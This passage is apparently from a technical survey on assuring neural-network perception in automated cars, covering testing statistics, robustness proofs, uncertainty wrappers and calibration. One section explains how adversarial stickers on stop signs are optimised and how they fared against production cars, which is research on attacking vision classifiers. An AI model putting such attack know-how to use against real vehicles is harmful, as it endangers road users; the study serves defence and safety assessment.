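This suggests that developers need at least some real photographs for each condition. They could photograph the same signs in dry weather and in rain, add artificial rain to the dry images, and check whether the network misreads the same signs in real and artificial rain. If it does, they have grounds for using artificial rain on signs they have photographed only in dry weather. *FogDrive* likewise advises checking any result from its simulated fog against real measurements.

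### Why a sticker can mislead a classifier

Unlike bad weather, an attacker can target a network's weak points. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a barely visible amount moves the score for "stop sign" by 0.001. Random changes of this size to all the numbers mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.06. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change to lower the score, the score falls by about 3. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can calculate the harmful directions in a similar way.

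The results of Berghoff and colleagues fit this explanation. Both networks were largely robust to random noise, but when the search could choose a small change for each pixel, the less accurate network was robust on only about half the images and the more accurate one on almost none.

An attacker at the roadside cannot control every pixel in the image of a real sign, so physical attacks make larger changes to a smaller area. The attacker prints a pattern on stickers or a poster, or projects it onto the sign with light. The pattern has to work from many distances and angles, so the attacker optimises it over many simulated views. To a person, the result may look like graffiti on a stop sign that is still readable.

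Researchers demonstrated such attacks on stop signs in 2018 with a method called RP2. They tested it on research models, not on the systems in production cars. Attackers usually can't inspect a manufacturer's network, so they have to design the pattern on a publicly available one and hope it also works on the car.

### Attacks on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how often that works on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They presented the study at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They rebuilt RP2 and two later attacks, designed each one using two public detectors, and put the stickers on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They then drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and checked whether the sign appeared on the dashboard.

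Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The researchers tried each one three times. The attack succeeded every time in two combinations, both on the stop sign and against the same car, and failed every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. But one of the two successes used RP2, which had worked on unfamiliar models only 18.9% of the time in its original tests, so a low average gives little assurance about any particular car.

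Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars store a sign's position once they have detected it. To check, they showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, although ordinary tracking keeps an object for three seconds at most.

This changes what an attacker has to achieve. To hide a sign, the stickers must work throughout the approach, since a single detection is enough for the car to store it. To make the car report a sign that does not exist, a fake has to work only once. If the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and the attack succeeds with probability f in each, then:

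- probability of hiding a real sign = fᵐ
- probability of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 0.5 and five stretches, an attack that hides a sign succeeds 3% of the time, and an attack that creates a false sign succeeds 97% of the time. The success rate averaged over single frames would be 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to measurements on research models whose inner workings the attacker knows. The RP2 stickers hid a stop sign in all frames at 25 to 30 m, but in 10% of frames at 5 to 10 m. The average success rate per frame was 56.8%, but the estimated probability of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6%.

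Like the calculation for missed frames, the formula assumes independence. Stickers that work in one stretch probably also work in the next, so the true probability of hiding a sign could be much higher.

Stored positions also cannot fully explain the road results, because the one car that did not store signs resisted every attack and the car that two attacks defeated did store them. Differences between the networks must have contributed. The low speed probably helped the cars too. At 5 mph, a sign first detected at 50 m stays in view for about 22 seconds, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. The tests took place only on sunny afternoons, and they recorded what appeared on a driver's display, which does not show how a driverless car would respond.

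### Defences

Developers can generate attacks and add the manipulated images to the training data with the correct labels. This mainly helps against attacks similar to those in training. Berghoff and colleagues note that researchers have proposed many defences and later broken many of them. A test with known attacks therefore shows only that a component resists those attacks, and an attacker may use a different one.

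Changes outside the network can also help, but they may reduce one kind of error while increasing another. If the car stores a sign only after detecting it in two of the five stretches, the probability of creating a false sign in the example above falls from 97% to 81%, but the probability of hiding a real one rises from 3% to 19%. Hiding a real stop sign is usually more dangerous than creating a false one.

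A map that lists stop signs and speed limits avoids this trade-off for the signs it contains, because a sticker on a sign does not alter the map. The map does not help with temporary signs at roadworks, and it can be wrong if it is outdated.

### What formal proofs cover

Any test, however thorough, checks a finite number of images. A formal robustness proof covers all possible changes within a stated limit. For an image x, a network f and a limit ε, it shows that:

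f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in any pixel

One way to prove robustness is to replace each pixel value with an interval, such as 118 to 122 instead of 120, and calculate the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can produce. If the lowest possible score for "30" is 4.1 and the highest possible score for any other class is 3.6, no change within these intervals can alter the answer. The intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, so the calculation often fails to prove robustness even when the image is robust.

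A robustness proof applies to one image and small changes to it. It does not show that the network's original answer was correct, and a network that confidently reads a 30 speed limit sign as 80 can have a proof for that answer too. The proof also does not cover images that nobody has checked, including those the car will record in future driving.

The limit also excludes most image changes that occur on the road. A black sticker on a white part of a sign can change a pixel by more than 200 brightness steps out of 255, while a proof can be useful with a limit of only two steps. Berghoff and colleagues reported in 2021 that most methods handled only small pixel changes, that even rotation was difficult, and that none worked for the large networks used in practice. They warned that such proofs can create a false sense of security unless developers also test for changes the proofs leave out.

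Cheng and colleagues show how a proof that a network's result is unaffected by image changes below a certain limit could support testing in simulation. If a synthetic image differs from a real one by less than that limit, the network must give the same result for both, so a test on the synthetic image is as good as a test on the real one. Simulated rain will rarely match real rain that closely, because shifting a streak by a few pixels is enough to exceed the limit.

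## What test results can show statistically

A component that passes every test may still fail in the next encounter, but statistics can put an upper limit on how often it will fail. The limit depends on the number of independent tests, which is usually far smaller than the number of images.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a component fails in each encounter with probability p, regardless of what happened in the others. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out every value of p for which such a run has a probability below 5%. The highest value they cannot rule out follows from:

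(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This value is the upper 95% confidence bound. A component with a higher error probability would pass the test less than one time in 20. The probability that this particular component is good enough also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test, so it need not be 95%.

The illustrative requirement for stop signs allows one failure in a million encounters, so testers would need about three million encounters without a failure to support it. At two stop signs an hour, that takes 1.5 million hours of driving. The same example allows one misreading in 5,000 encounters for speed-limit signs. Supporting that requirement takes 15,000 encounters without a misreading, or 3,000 hours at five signs an hour, which a manufacturer could manage.

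Each failure raises the bound, to 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. A component also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails at a rate of one in a million encounters would complete three million without a failure only 5% of the time, and one that fails a tenth as often would do so 74% of the time.

### Thirty images of one sign

The GTSRB test set contains 12,630 images but only about 421 physical signs, with 30 images of each. If the images were independent, a perfect score would give an upper limit of 3/12,630, or 0.024%, on the error probability. If each sign counts as one test, the upper limit is 3/421, or 0.71%, and it applies to the probability that the classifier misreads at least one of the 30 images of a new sign.

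Stallkamp and colleagues knew that images of the same sign are not statistically independent. Their car recorded between 5 and 250 images per sign, depending mainly on its speed, and images taken at low speed were nearly identical. Using every image would have overrepresented stop signs and other signs that cars pass slowly.

The 30 images of each sign still differ in size, blur and light, so together they contain more information than a single image. By a rule from survey statistics, if there are m images per sign and errors on the same sign have correlation ρ, n images carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For ρ = 0.5, the test set is equivalent to about 815 independent images, and the limit on the error rate is 0.37%. But ρ can't be estimated from a perfect score, which has no errors, so it is safer to count each sign as a single observation.

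The limits for individual sign types are much weaker. The test set has an average of ten physical signs of each type, and a perfect score on ten signs gives an upper limit of 26% on the error probability. For a type with two signs, the limit is 78%.

### Matching the test to the road

These bounds apply only if the test resembles actual use. An operational profile describes that use by listing the conditions a component will meet and how often each occurs. If testers draw encounters at random from the profile, the simple bound holds for the whole. If they don't, they can weight the results. When no condition produced a failure, the bound becomes:

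overall error probability ≤ 3 × the largest value of (share of use / number of tests) among all conditions

In the worst case, all undetected errors occur in the condition with the fewest tests relative to its share of encounters. Suppose 20% of encounters happen at night, and a test without failures covers 9,900 encounters by day and 100 at night. The upper bound on the overall error rate is then 3 × 0.2/100, or 0.6%. With 8,000 encounters by day and 2,000 at night, it would be 0.03%. GTSRB has no night images, so a perfect score on it could not rule out that the classifier misreads every sign at night.

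Scenario-based testing overrepresents dangerous situations to find failures sooner. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) model the probability of failure per scenario and find that neither this approach nor ordinary test driving is always better. For instance, extra tests in heavy rain are useful if the component fails mostly in heavy rain, but they reveal little about failures the testers didn't expect.

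Reliability models for neural networks apply the same weighting to much smaller units. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides all possible inputs into small cells, estimates how reliably the network labels inputs correctly in each cell, and weights the cells by how often inputs from them occur in use. This gives a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. The method uses more information than a count of correct answers, because a network that labels an image correctly but mislabels many slightly altered versions of it gets a worse estimate.

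Even a small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in half produces more than 10⁹⁰⁰ cells, so developers can examine only a tiny selection and have to assume that the rest behave similarly.

Weighting also requires detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can stop a car from carrying out a planned manoeuvre. In its example, testers count only decisions made by one software version in one set of conditions, such as a dry city junction by day at 10 to 15 m/s. They find two needless interventions and two missed ones among 50,000 decisions.

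A coarser log would record only four failures, without their types. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The two researchers also concede that successive decisions are at best approximately independent.

### Wrong labels

In a test with three million encounters, if 0.1% of the labels were wrong, a perfect component would produce about 3,000 apparent failures. Testers can review these and correct the labels, but they have no reason to review cases where the label and the component agree, even if both are wrong. If the annotators and the detector both miss a pedestrian, the test therefore does not count a failure.

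If annotators overlook a share u of the pedestrians that the detector misses, the bound after a test with no recorded misses rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − u)n). With u = 0.5, it doubles. Annotators probably overlook a larger share of these pedestrians than of pedestrians in general, because a dark, half-hidden figure is hard for both people and networks to detect. Developers could estimate u by having a second team label a sample using lidar or images taken closer to the pedestrian.

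Testers sometimes cannot be sure whether a monitor was right to intervene. If it makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Testers have to simulate what the car would have done otherwise, and the simulation can be wrong. Salako and Muhammad mention this problem but leave it out of their model.

### Reusing a test set

A developer who tests many versions and keeps the best one selects partly for luck. A classifier that misclassifies 1% of signs has a 1.5% chance of a perfect score on a test of 421 signs. If a developer tests 50 such classifiers and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 52%.

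Testers can correct for the number of attempts if the developer fixes it in advance. For 50 attempts, they divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 50, which raises the bound from 3/n to 6.9/n. They cannot make this correction when developers adjust each version in response to the last result, or when the number of attempts is unknown, as with GTSRB's public leaderboard. Independent testers therefore use labelled data that they withhold from developers, called verification data.

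Even verification data become less useful with repeated use, because developers learn something about the data from each reported failure. Strictly speaking, the count of successful tests also restarts at zero after retraining.

### Counting miles instead of signs

The same arithmetic applies to whole vehicles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how many miles automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. For a confidence level C and a probability R of driving a mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles is:

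n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table shows the miles needed for each rate at 95% confidence.

| Result to demonstrate | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
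| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is for cars that really are 20% safer and a test with an 80% chance of showing it. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety by test driving alone. They consider their figures optimistic because the calculations treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

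In a mailing-list reply, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) suggests counting crashes instead of deaths. Bishop argues that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from being fatal, and that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. This assumes that crashes of automated cars are as deadly on average as those of human drivers, which is doubtful for perception errors because a seat belt doesn't protect a pedestrian the car failed to detect.

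Another reply uses what developers know before they start driving. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, begin with a confidence θ that the car meets an ambitious design goal ε, in their example a death rate 100 times lower than for human drivers. The question is how many miles without a death justify the more modest claim that its rate is at most p. Many different prior beliefs are compatible with θ, so they calculate with the least favourable one:

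confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that doesn't is only just worse than p, which makes it hard to detect. Showing with 95% confidence that the car is as safe as human drivers takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million if θ = 0.9, and 476 million if θ = 0.1.

For the stop-sign requirement, the formula gives about 750,000 encounters instead of three million if the design goal is one failure in 100 million encounters and θ = 0.9. But developers would have to justify setting θ at 0.9. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means, but a neural network that reads signs offers no comparable basis.

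The advantage also disappears when failures occur. With 43 deaths, showing a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would take 79 billion miles by this method and 5 billion by Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

The method can also carry evidence over to a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If developers are certain that the new version is no worse, they need no further miles. If they are 99% confident, they need 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, they need 170 million. A car with no history needs only 69 million because the calculation for it starts from a 90% belief that the car meets the design goal. The calculation for the new version assumes only that it is probably no worse than the old one.

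### Splitting the target between sensors

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimate how many labelled images a direct test of perception would take. Their most favourable case assumes one death per 250 million km of human driving and one image every 10 m, which gives 25 billion images. They multiply this by 3 for the confidence bound, by 10 because people expect more of machines, and by 2 because perception errors may cause only half the deaths, for a total of 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost over €1.1 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

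Redundancy could reduce this number. Suppose a camera network and a lidar network can each make the car brake, so that it misses a pedestrian only if both do. If each fails with probability p and their failures are independent, both fail together with probability p². To reach one failure in a million, each then has to achieve only one in 1,000. With a correlation ρ between their failures, the formula becomes:

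probability that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

The table applies this to a target of one joint failure in a million. It assumes separate tests of the two networks with no failures in either test, and it uses 97.5% confidence for each bound so that both hold together with 95% confidence.

| Correlation | Allowed failure rate of each network | Tests for both networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 7,400 |
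| 0.01 | 1 in 10,100 | 75,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 600,000 | 4.4 million |

At a correlation of 0.6, testing the networks separately requires more data than testing them together, which requires three million encounters. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated a case in which independence reduces the number of images required from 1.5 trillion to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 reduces it only to 37 billion.

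They then measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between pairs of small networks that recognised handwritten letters or everyday objects. Training the two networks on different images lowered the correlation, but using different architectures hardly changed it. On the images that both networks classified most confidently, their errors coincided almost completely. Wrong labels could explain some of this, since two networks that correctly recognise a mislabelled image would both be counted as wrong.

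These networks were simple, and both networks in each pair processed the same kind of image, so a camera and a lidar may well fail together less often than they did. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing networks three-dimensional digits from several directions. This lowered the correlation between failures further, but not nearly enough to treat them as independent.

Developers would also have to demonstrate that the correlation is low, around 0.001 in the example above, and showing that takes roughly as many encounters as testing the two networks together. A physical argument that fog or darkness affects the sensors differently can support the claim, but it can't establish how low the correlation is. If either network can trigger braking, the car also brakes for the false positives of both.

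### Weighting errors by danger

All these calculations count failures, so testers have to decide which errors count and how much. Average precision (AP) treats a missed car 50 m away in another lane the same as one 10 m ahead. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, instead give each object three scores between 0 and 1. The scores depend on its distance d, on how close it will pass if both vehicles keep their speed and direction, and on how soon. The distance score is 1 − d²/D², where D is the distance beyond which objects no longer matter, and the other two have the same form. The weight of the object is:

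κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance)(1 − κ_path)(1 − κ_time)

With limits of 50 m, 10 m and 10 seconds, a car 30 m away that will pass within 2 m in 3 seconds gets a weight of 0.999. A car 40 m away that is moving away gets 0.36. But a car 10 m away that is moving away still gets 0.96, because one high score is enough for a high weight, so the weights are not probabilities of a crash.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes with 1,500 combinations of limits. The weighted ranking differed from the AP ranking in 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the true position, and in 1,425 when the tolerance was 4 m. The detector with the highest AP often did not come first in the weighted ranking.

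The differences behind these changes are small. In one example, the leading detector had an AP of 0.722 and the other had 0.717, but their weighted scores were 0.7895 and 0.7903. The data come from 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, and without confidence intervals a difference of 0.0008 is no reason to prefer either detector.

A measure in physical units is easier to interpret. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake because of an error. For a stationary object at distance R, a speed v and a reaction time t, the deceleration is:

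a = v² / (2(R − vt))

At 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a stopped car 40 m ahead requires braking at 2.7 m/s², and one 20 m ahead requires 6.1 m/s². For each missed object, Kaul and colleagues record the highest braking required during the miss. For each phantom object, they multiply the average braking by its duration to get the speed the car would lose unnecessarily.

They tested three detection and tracking systems on nuScenes and on Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. On nuScenes, CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239) but caused a third less unnecessary braking, because its phantoms disappeared sooner. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint reported more phantom cars and also caused more unnecessary braking. The nuScenes result for cars was the only case, across both datasets and for both cars and trucks, in which the weighted totals ranked the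 systems differently from a simple count. For missed objects, the two methods always ranked the systems in the same order.

Kaul and colleagues' collision check ignores lanes, so about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were not in the ego vehicle's path. They recommend their measures for finding errors worth investigating, not for certifying a vehicle.

The direction of a position error also matters. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) and *USC* (2022) both treat a box placed too far away as unsafe, because the car may then brake too late. The 2025 paper counts such a detection as a miss if the error exceeds a set limit. *USC* reports that its measure reveals many unsafe detections that AP does not show.

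Weights can also fail in the cases that matter most, such as a pedestrian walking along the kerb, who is not on a collision course until they turn towards the road. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested established criticality measures on simulated accidents. Time to collision, the most common measure, identified only 3% of the critical pedestrians, and the best of the others had 28% recall and 61% precision. The paper's own measure, which considers everywhere a pedestrian could walk, had 45% recall and 96% precision. The comparison favoured this measure, because one of the paper's two rules for labelling pedestrians as critical uses nearly the same idea.

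Plain AP predicts collisions better than this criticism suggests. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz et al., 2023) tested 16 lidar detectors one at a time in the same simulated car on 36 city routes. The correlation between a detector's AP and its number of collisions had an absolute value of 0.903. Giving nearby objects more weight in AP raised this to 0.955. The value was 0.770 for a measure of how much detection errors changed the planned path.

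The study used a single planner. Half of the detectors were versions from midway through training, which probably widened the differences in quality and made the detectors easier to rank. The high correlation supports using AP to choose between detectors, but it cannot be used to convert an AP value into collisions per hour.

For putting a numerical limit on the miss rate, reporting misses separately by level of danger is more useful than a single weighted score. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) calculates recall separately for objects at different levels of collision risk, so a confidence bound can be applied to each group. If a test contains 10,000 independent objects and 100 of them pose an imminent collision risk, a detector that finds all 10,000 has an upper bound on its miss rate of 0.03% overall, but 3% for those 100.

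## Detecting unreliable outputs while the vehicle drives

A component with a low average error rate can still be unreliable in heavy rain or when a sign is dirty. Software in the car can try to recognise such cases and warn the planner. The network already produces a confidence score for each output, but that score is not an error probability.

### Why the confidence score is not enough

A classifier first computes a raw score z for each class, then converts the raw scores into confidence scores:

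confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all classes j

T is normally 1. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, so the network can keep raising its scores on training images it already classifies correctly without becoming more accurate on new images. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, warn that such scores are mostly not real probabilities and tend to be overconfident.

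Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the raw scores by a number T chosen using separate labelled images. If only two classes are plausible and their raw scores differ by 9.2, the confidence is 99.99% with T = 1 and 99% with T = 2. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) calls temperature scaling a simple remedy for overconfidence. But T is the same for every image, so a clear image and a rainy one with equal raw scores get equal confidence. The correction also relies on the labelled images resembling those the car will record. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that, on unfamiliar data, wrong detections can have high scores and correct ones low scores.

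Testers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group detections by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of correct detections, and average the differences:

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of detections in the group × |share correct − average confidence|)

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for four of them.

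| Detector | Clear | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.284 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.548 | 0.579 |

YOLO11m was slightly better calibrated at night than by day, but its average precision fell by 54% and it found only 36% of the people, compared with 55% by day. The expected calibration error (ECE) covers only the boxes a detector reports, so missed pedestrians do not affect it. The ECE can also stay small when a detector reports many low-scoring boxes that are almost all wrong, because their low scores match their low accuracy.

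Detectors give a confidence for each object they report but none for the areas where they report nothing, and a planner may treat those areas as free. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) describes this as a major gap in safety research.

### How an uncertainty wrapper works

An uncertainty wrapper leaves the network unchanged and estimates the error probability from outside. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced the method with traffic sign recognition as the example. It separates three sources of uncertainty:

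- Model fit: the network makes some errors even on good images.
- Input quality: rain, darkness, dirt and other quality deficits cause additional errors.
- Scope compliance: the car may be somewhere the developers did not design or test the component for.

Developers first choose quality factors, which are properties that affect recognition and that the car can measure, such as rain detected by a sensor or the size of a traffic sign in the image. They then run the network on labelled images and record which answers are wrong. An algorithm builds a decision tree by finding the factor and threshold that best separate wrong answers from correct ones, splitting the cases there, and repeating this within each group. One of the final groups might contain small signs in heavy rain. Experts can read the tree and question a split that makes no sense.

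The error rates in these groups would be too optimistic, because the algorithm chose the splits to fit the same cases. Developers therefore sort new calibration cases with the finished tree. For a group with n cases and k errors, the upper bound q at confidence level C is the value for which:

probability of k or fewer errors in n cases = 1 − C

If a group has no errors, its bound is q = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n), as in any test without a failure. In their study of sign series, Groß and colleagues used C = 99.9% and at least 200 cases per group. An error-free group of 200 then has a bound of 3.4%, and one of about 960 has a bound of 0.72%. Smaller groups describe the situation more precisely but have higher bounds.

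A small change in the situation can make the uncertainty bound jump if it crosses the limit between two groups. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) give the example that the bound could change considerably when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 m to 15.1 m. They tested five alternatives with smoother transitions on simulated pedestrians. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising, but they are harder to interpret and need more computing time.

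The wrapper also estimates s, an upper bound on the probability that the car is outside the component's scope. No test set can represent everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach assume that every output there is wrong. The combined bound is:

u = q(1 − s) + s

### One sign, three error bounds

Kläs and Jöckel illustrate this in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* with a network that recognises a 50 km/h sign in three situations. The wrapper also receives the car's GPS position and rain sensor reading, and calculates its bounds at a confidence level such as 99.99%.

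| Position | Rain | Upper bound on error probability |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 100% |
| Mannheim, Germany | None | 0.2% |
| Mannheim, Germany | 7 mm per hour | 1.7% |

New York is outside the scope, so s = 1 and u = 1, whatever the value of q. In Mannheim s is practically zero, so the bound comes from the decision tree. If the network's own score were 99.9% in all three cases, reading it as a probability would give an error rate of 0.1%, which is half the bound in dry weather and 1/17 of the bound in rain. If the car were near the border of the scope and had a 1% chance of being outside it, the bound in dry weather would be 0.002 × 0.99 + 0.01, or 1.2%.

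A bound of 100% means only that the developers have no evidence for a lower bound, so the reading may still be correct. Here the caution is justified, because a 50 on a sign in New York means miles per hour.

The wrapper cannot account for causes that none of its factors cover. If a sticker covers part of the sign in Mannheim and no factor detects stickers, the bound stays at 0.2%. That figure is also an average for the group, which may include a few signs that the network always misreads. False alarms are common by design. If the planner ignored every sign in the 1.7% group, it would discard at least 98 correct readings for every two wrong ones.

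Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, calculate how much such warnings can contribute. Their example is a component that may miss a stop sign without a warning in at most 0.2% of images that show one. Let e be the upper bound on the miss rate from testing, d the share of misses that trigger a warning, and g the share of out-of-scope cases that the car detects. Apart from a negligible term, their formula is:

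probability of a miss without a warning ≤ e(1 − s)(1 − d) + s(1 − g)

With s = 0.05% and no warnings, tests must show that e is at most 0.15%. If the monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, the lower confidence bound on d is 30%, and e may rise to 0.21%. Adding a GPS check that detects about half the out-of-scope cases raises the limit to 0.25%. Together, the two measures raise the limit on e by about two thirds, which is useful but far less than the factor of 1,000 that a weak component might need.

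### Combining successive images of one sign

A basic wrapper assesses each image separately. Groß and colleagues extended it to a series of images showing the same sign. After each image, the software takes a majority vote of all the labels so far, and the most recent label decides a tie. A second decision tree then uses four additional factors:

- the share of images that agree with the vote
- the number of images so far
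- the number of different labels so far
- the sum of the certainties (1 − u) of the images that agree with the vote

The researchers divided GTSRB's 1,307 training series into 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing, and degraded the images as described earlier. For comparison, they also combined the bounds for single images by multiplying them, taking the lowest or taking the highest. Multiplying is the most dangerous because errors on the same sign are not independent.

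The Brier score in the table is the average of (u − y)², where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. Overconfidence measures how far the estimates fall below the actual error rates. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single images, basic wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, basic wrapper | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, product of bounds | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
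| Vote, lowest bound | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, highest bound | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

Voting over series of ten images reduced the average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. The time-series wrapper's lowest bound was 0.72%, which applied to 65.9% of cases. The basic wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to just over half as many cases. Two of the four factors, the share of agreeing images and the sum of certainties, were enough to achieve the best Brier score.

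The bound of 0.72% is probably too optimistic, because its calculation treats images of the same sign as independent. The calibration data show only 392 physical signs. Even if the network had read all of them correctly, counting each sign once would give a bound of 1.7% at the same confidence level. The time-series wrapper also can't identify a sign that the network misreads the same way every time, because all the images agree and their certainties add up.

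### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Developers run the network on labelled calibration images and calculate an error value for each, for example 1 minus the confidence in the correct class. With 99 images and a 95% target, they take the 95th smallest value as the cutoff. For a new image, the set contains every class whose error value does not exceed this cutoff. A clear speed-limit sign might give {30}. A blurred one might give {30, 80}, and the planner can then keep to 30. A poor network still meets the 95% target, but its sets are larger.

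For bounding boxes, conformal prediction gives a range for each edge. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) divides the permitted error probability equally among the four edges, so that the probability of any edge falling outside its range stays within the limit. It also widens or narrows each range based on the network's uncertainty about that edge. On three driving datasets, these adjusted ranges gave up to 19% higher IoU than fixed-width ranges, without reducing the share of boxes covered.

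The guarantee holds only if the calibration images come from the same mix of conditions that the vehicle meets while driving. Even then it is an average, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it need not hold for subgroups. If a fifth of all signs appear at night, 95% coverage overall could mean 99% by day and only 79% at night.

Sets and ranges for reported objects also do nothing about missed ones. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, therefore apply a related method to the detector's confidence threshold. For a permitted average miss rate α and n calibration images, they choose the highest threshold that satisfies:

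(n × measured miss rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The target miss rate, α, was 20%. On photographs of bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog. A separate threshold for each kind of weather kept the miss rate below 20% but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. In another dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, and lowering that rate to 20% produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At 30 images a second, 117 per image is about 3,500 false alarms a second, which tracking or another sensor would have to filter out.

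A miss rate of 20% is still very high, but much lower rates are hard to guarantee. Even if the detector misses nothing during calibration, α can't be lower than 1/(n + 1) under the formula, so a limit of one in a million would take about a million calibration images for each kind of weather.

Taylor and colleagues also propose a rule that starts from the cost of false alarms. If developers accept λ false alarms to avoid one miss, the software keeps every box whose probability p of being real satisfies:

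p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 99, the rule keeps any box with at least a 1% chance of being real. It needs calibrated probabilities, and it can't recover an object if the detector produces no candidate box for it.

### Input unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detectors flag unfamiliar input. One simple method, MaxLogit, does this when the model's highest raw class score is low. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a newer method for lidar and shows it detecting armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats. In the paper's forest scenes, MaxLogit and another older method wrongly mark tree trunks as unknown objects. Braking for these false alarms would make a car impractical on forest roads.

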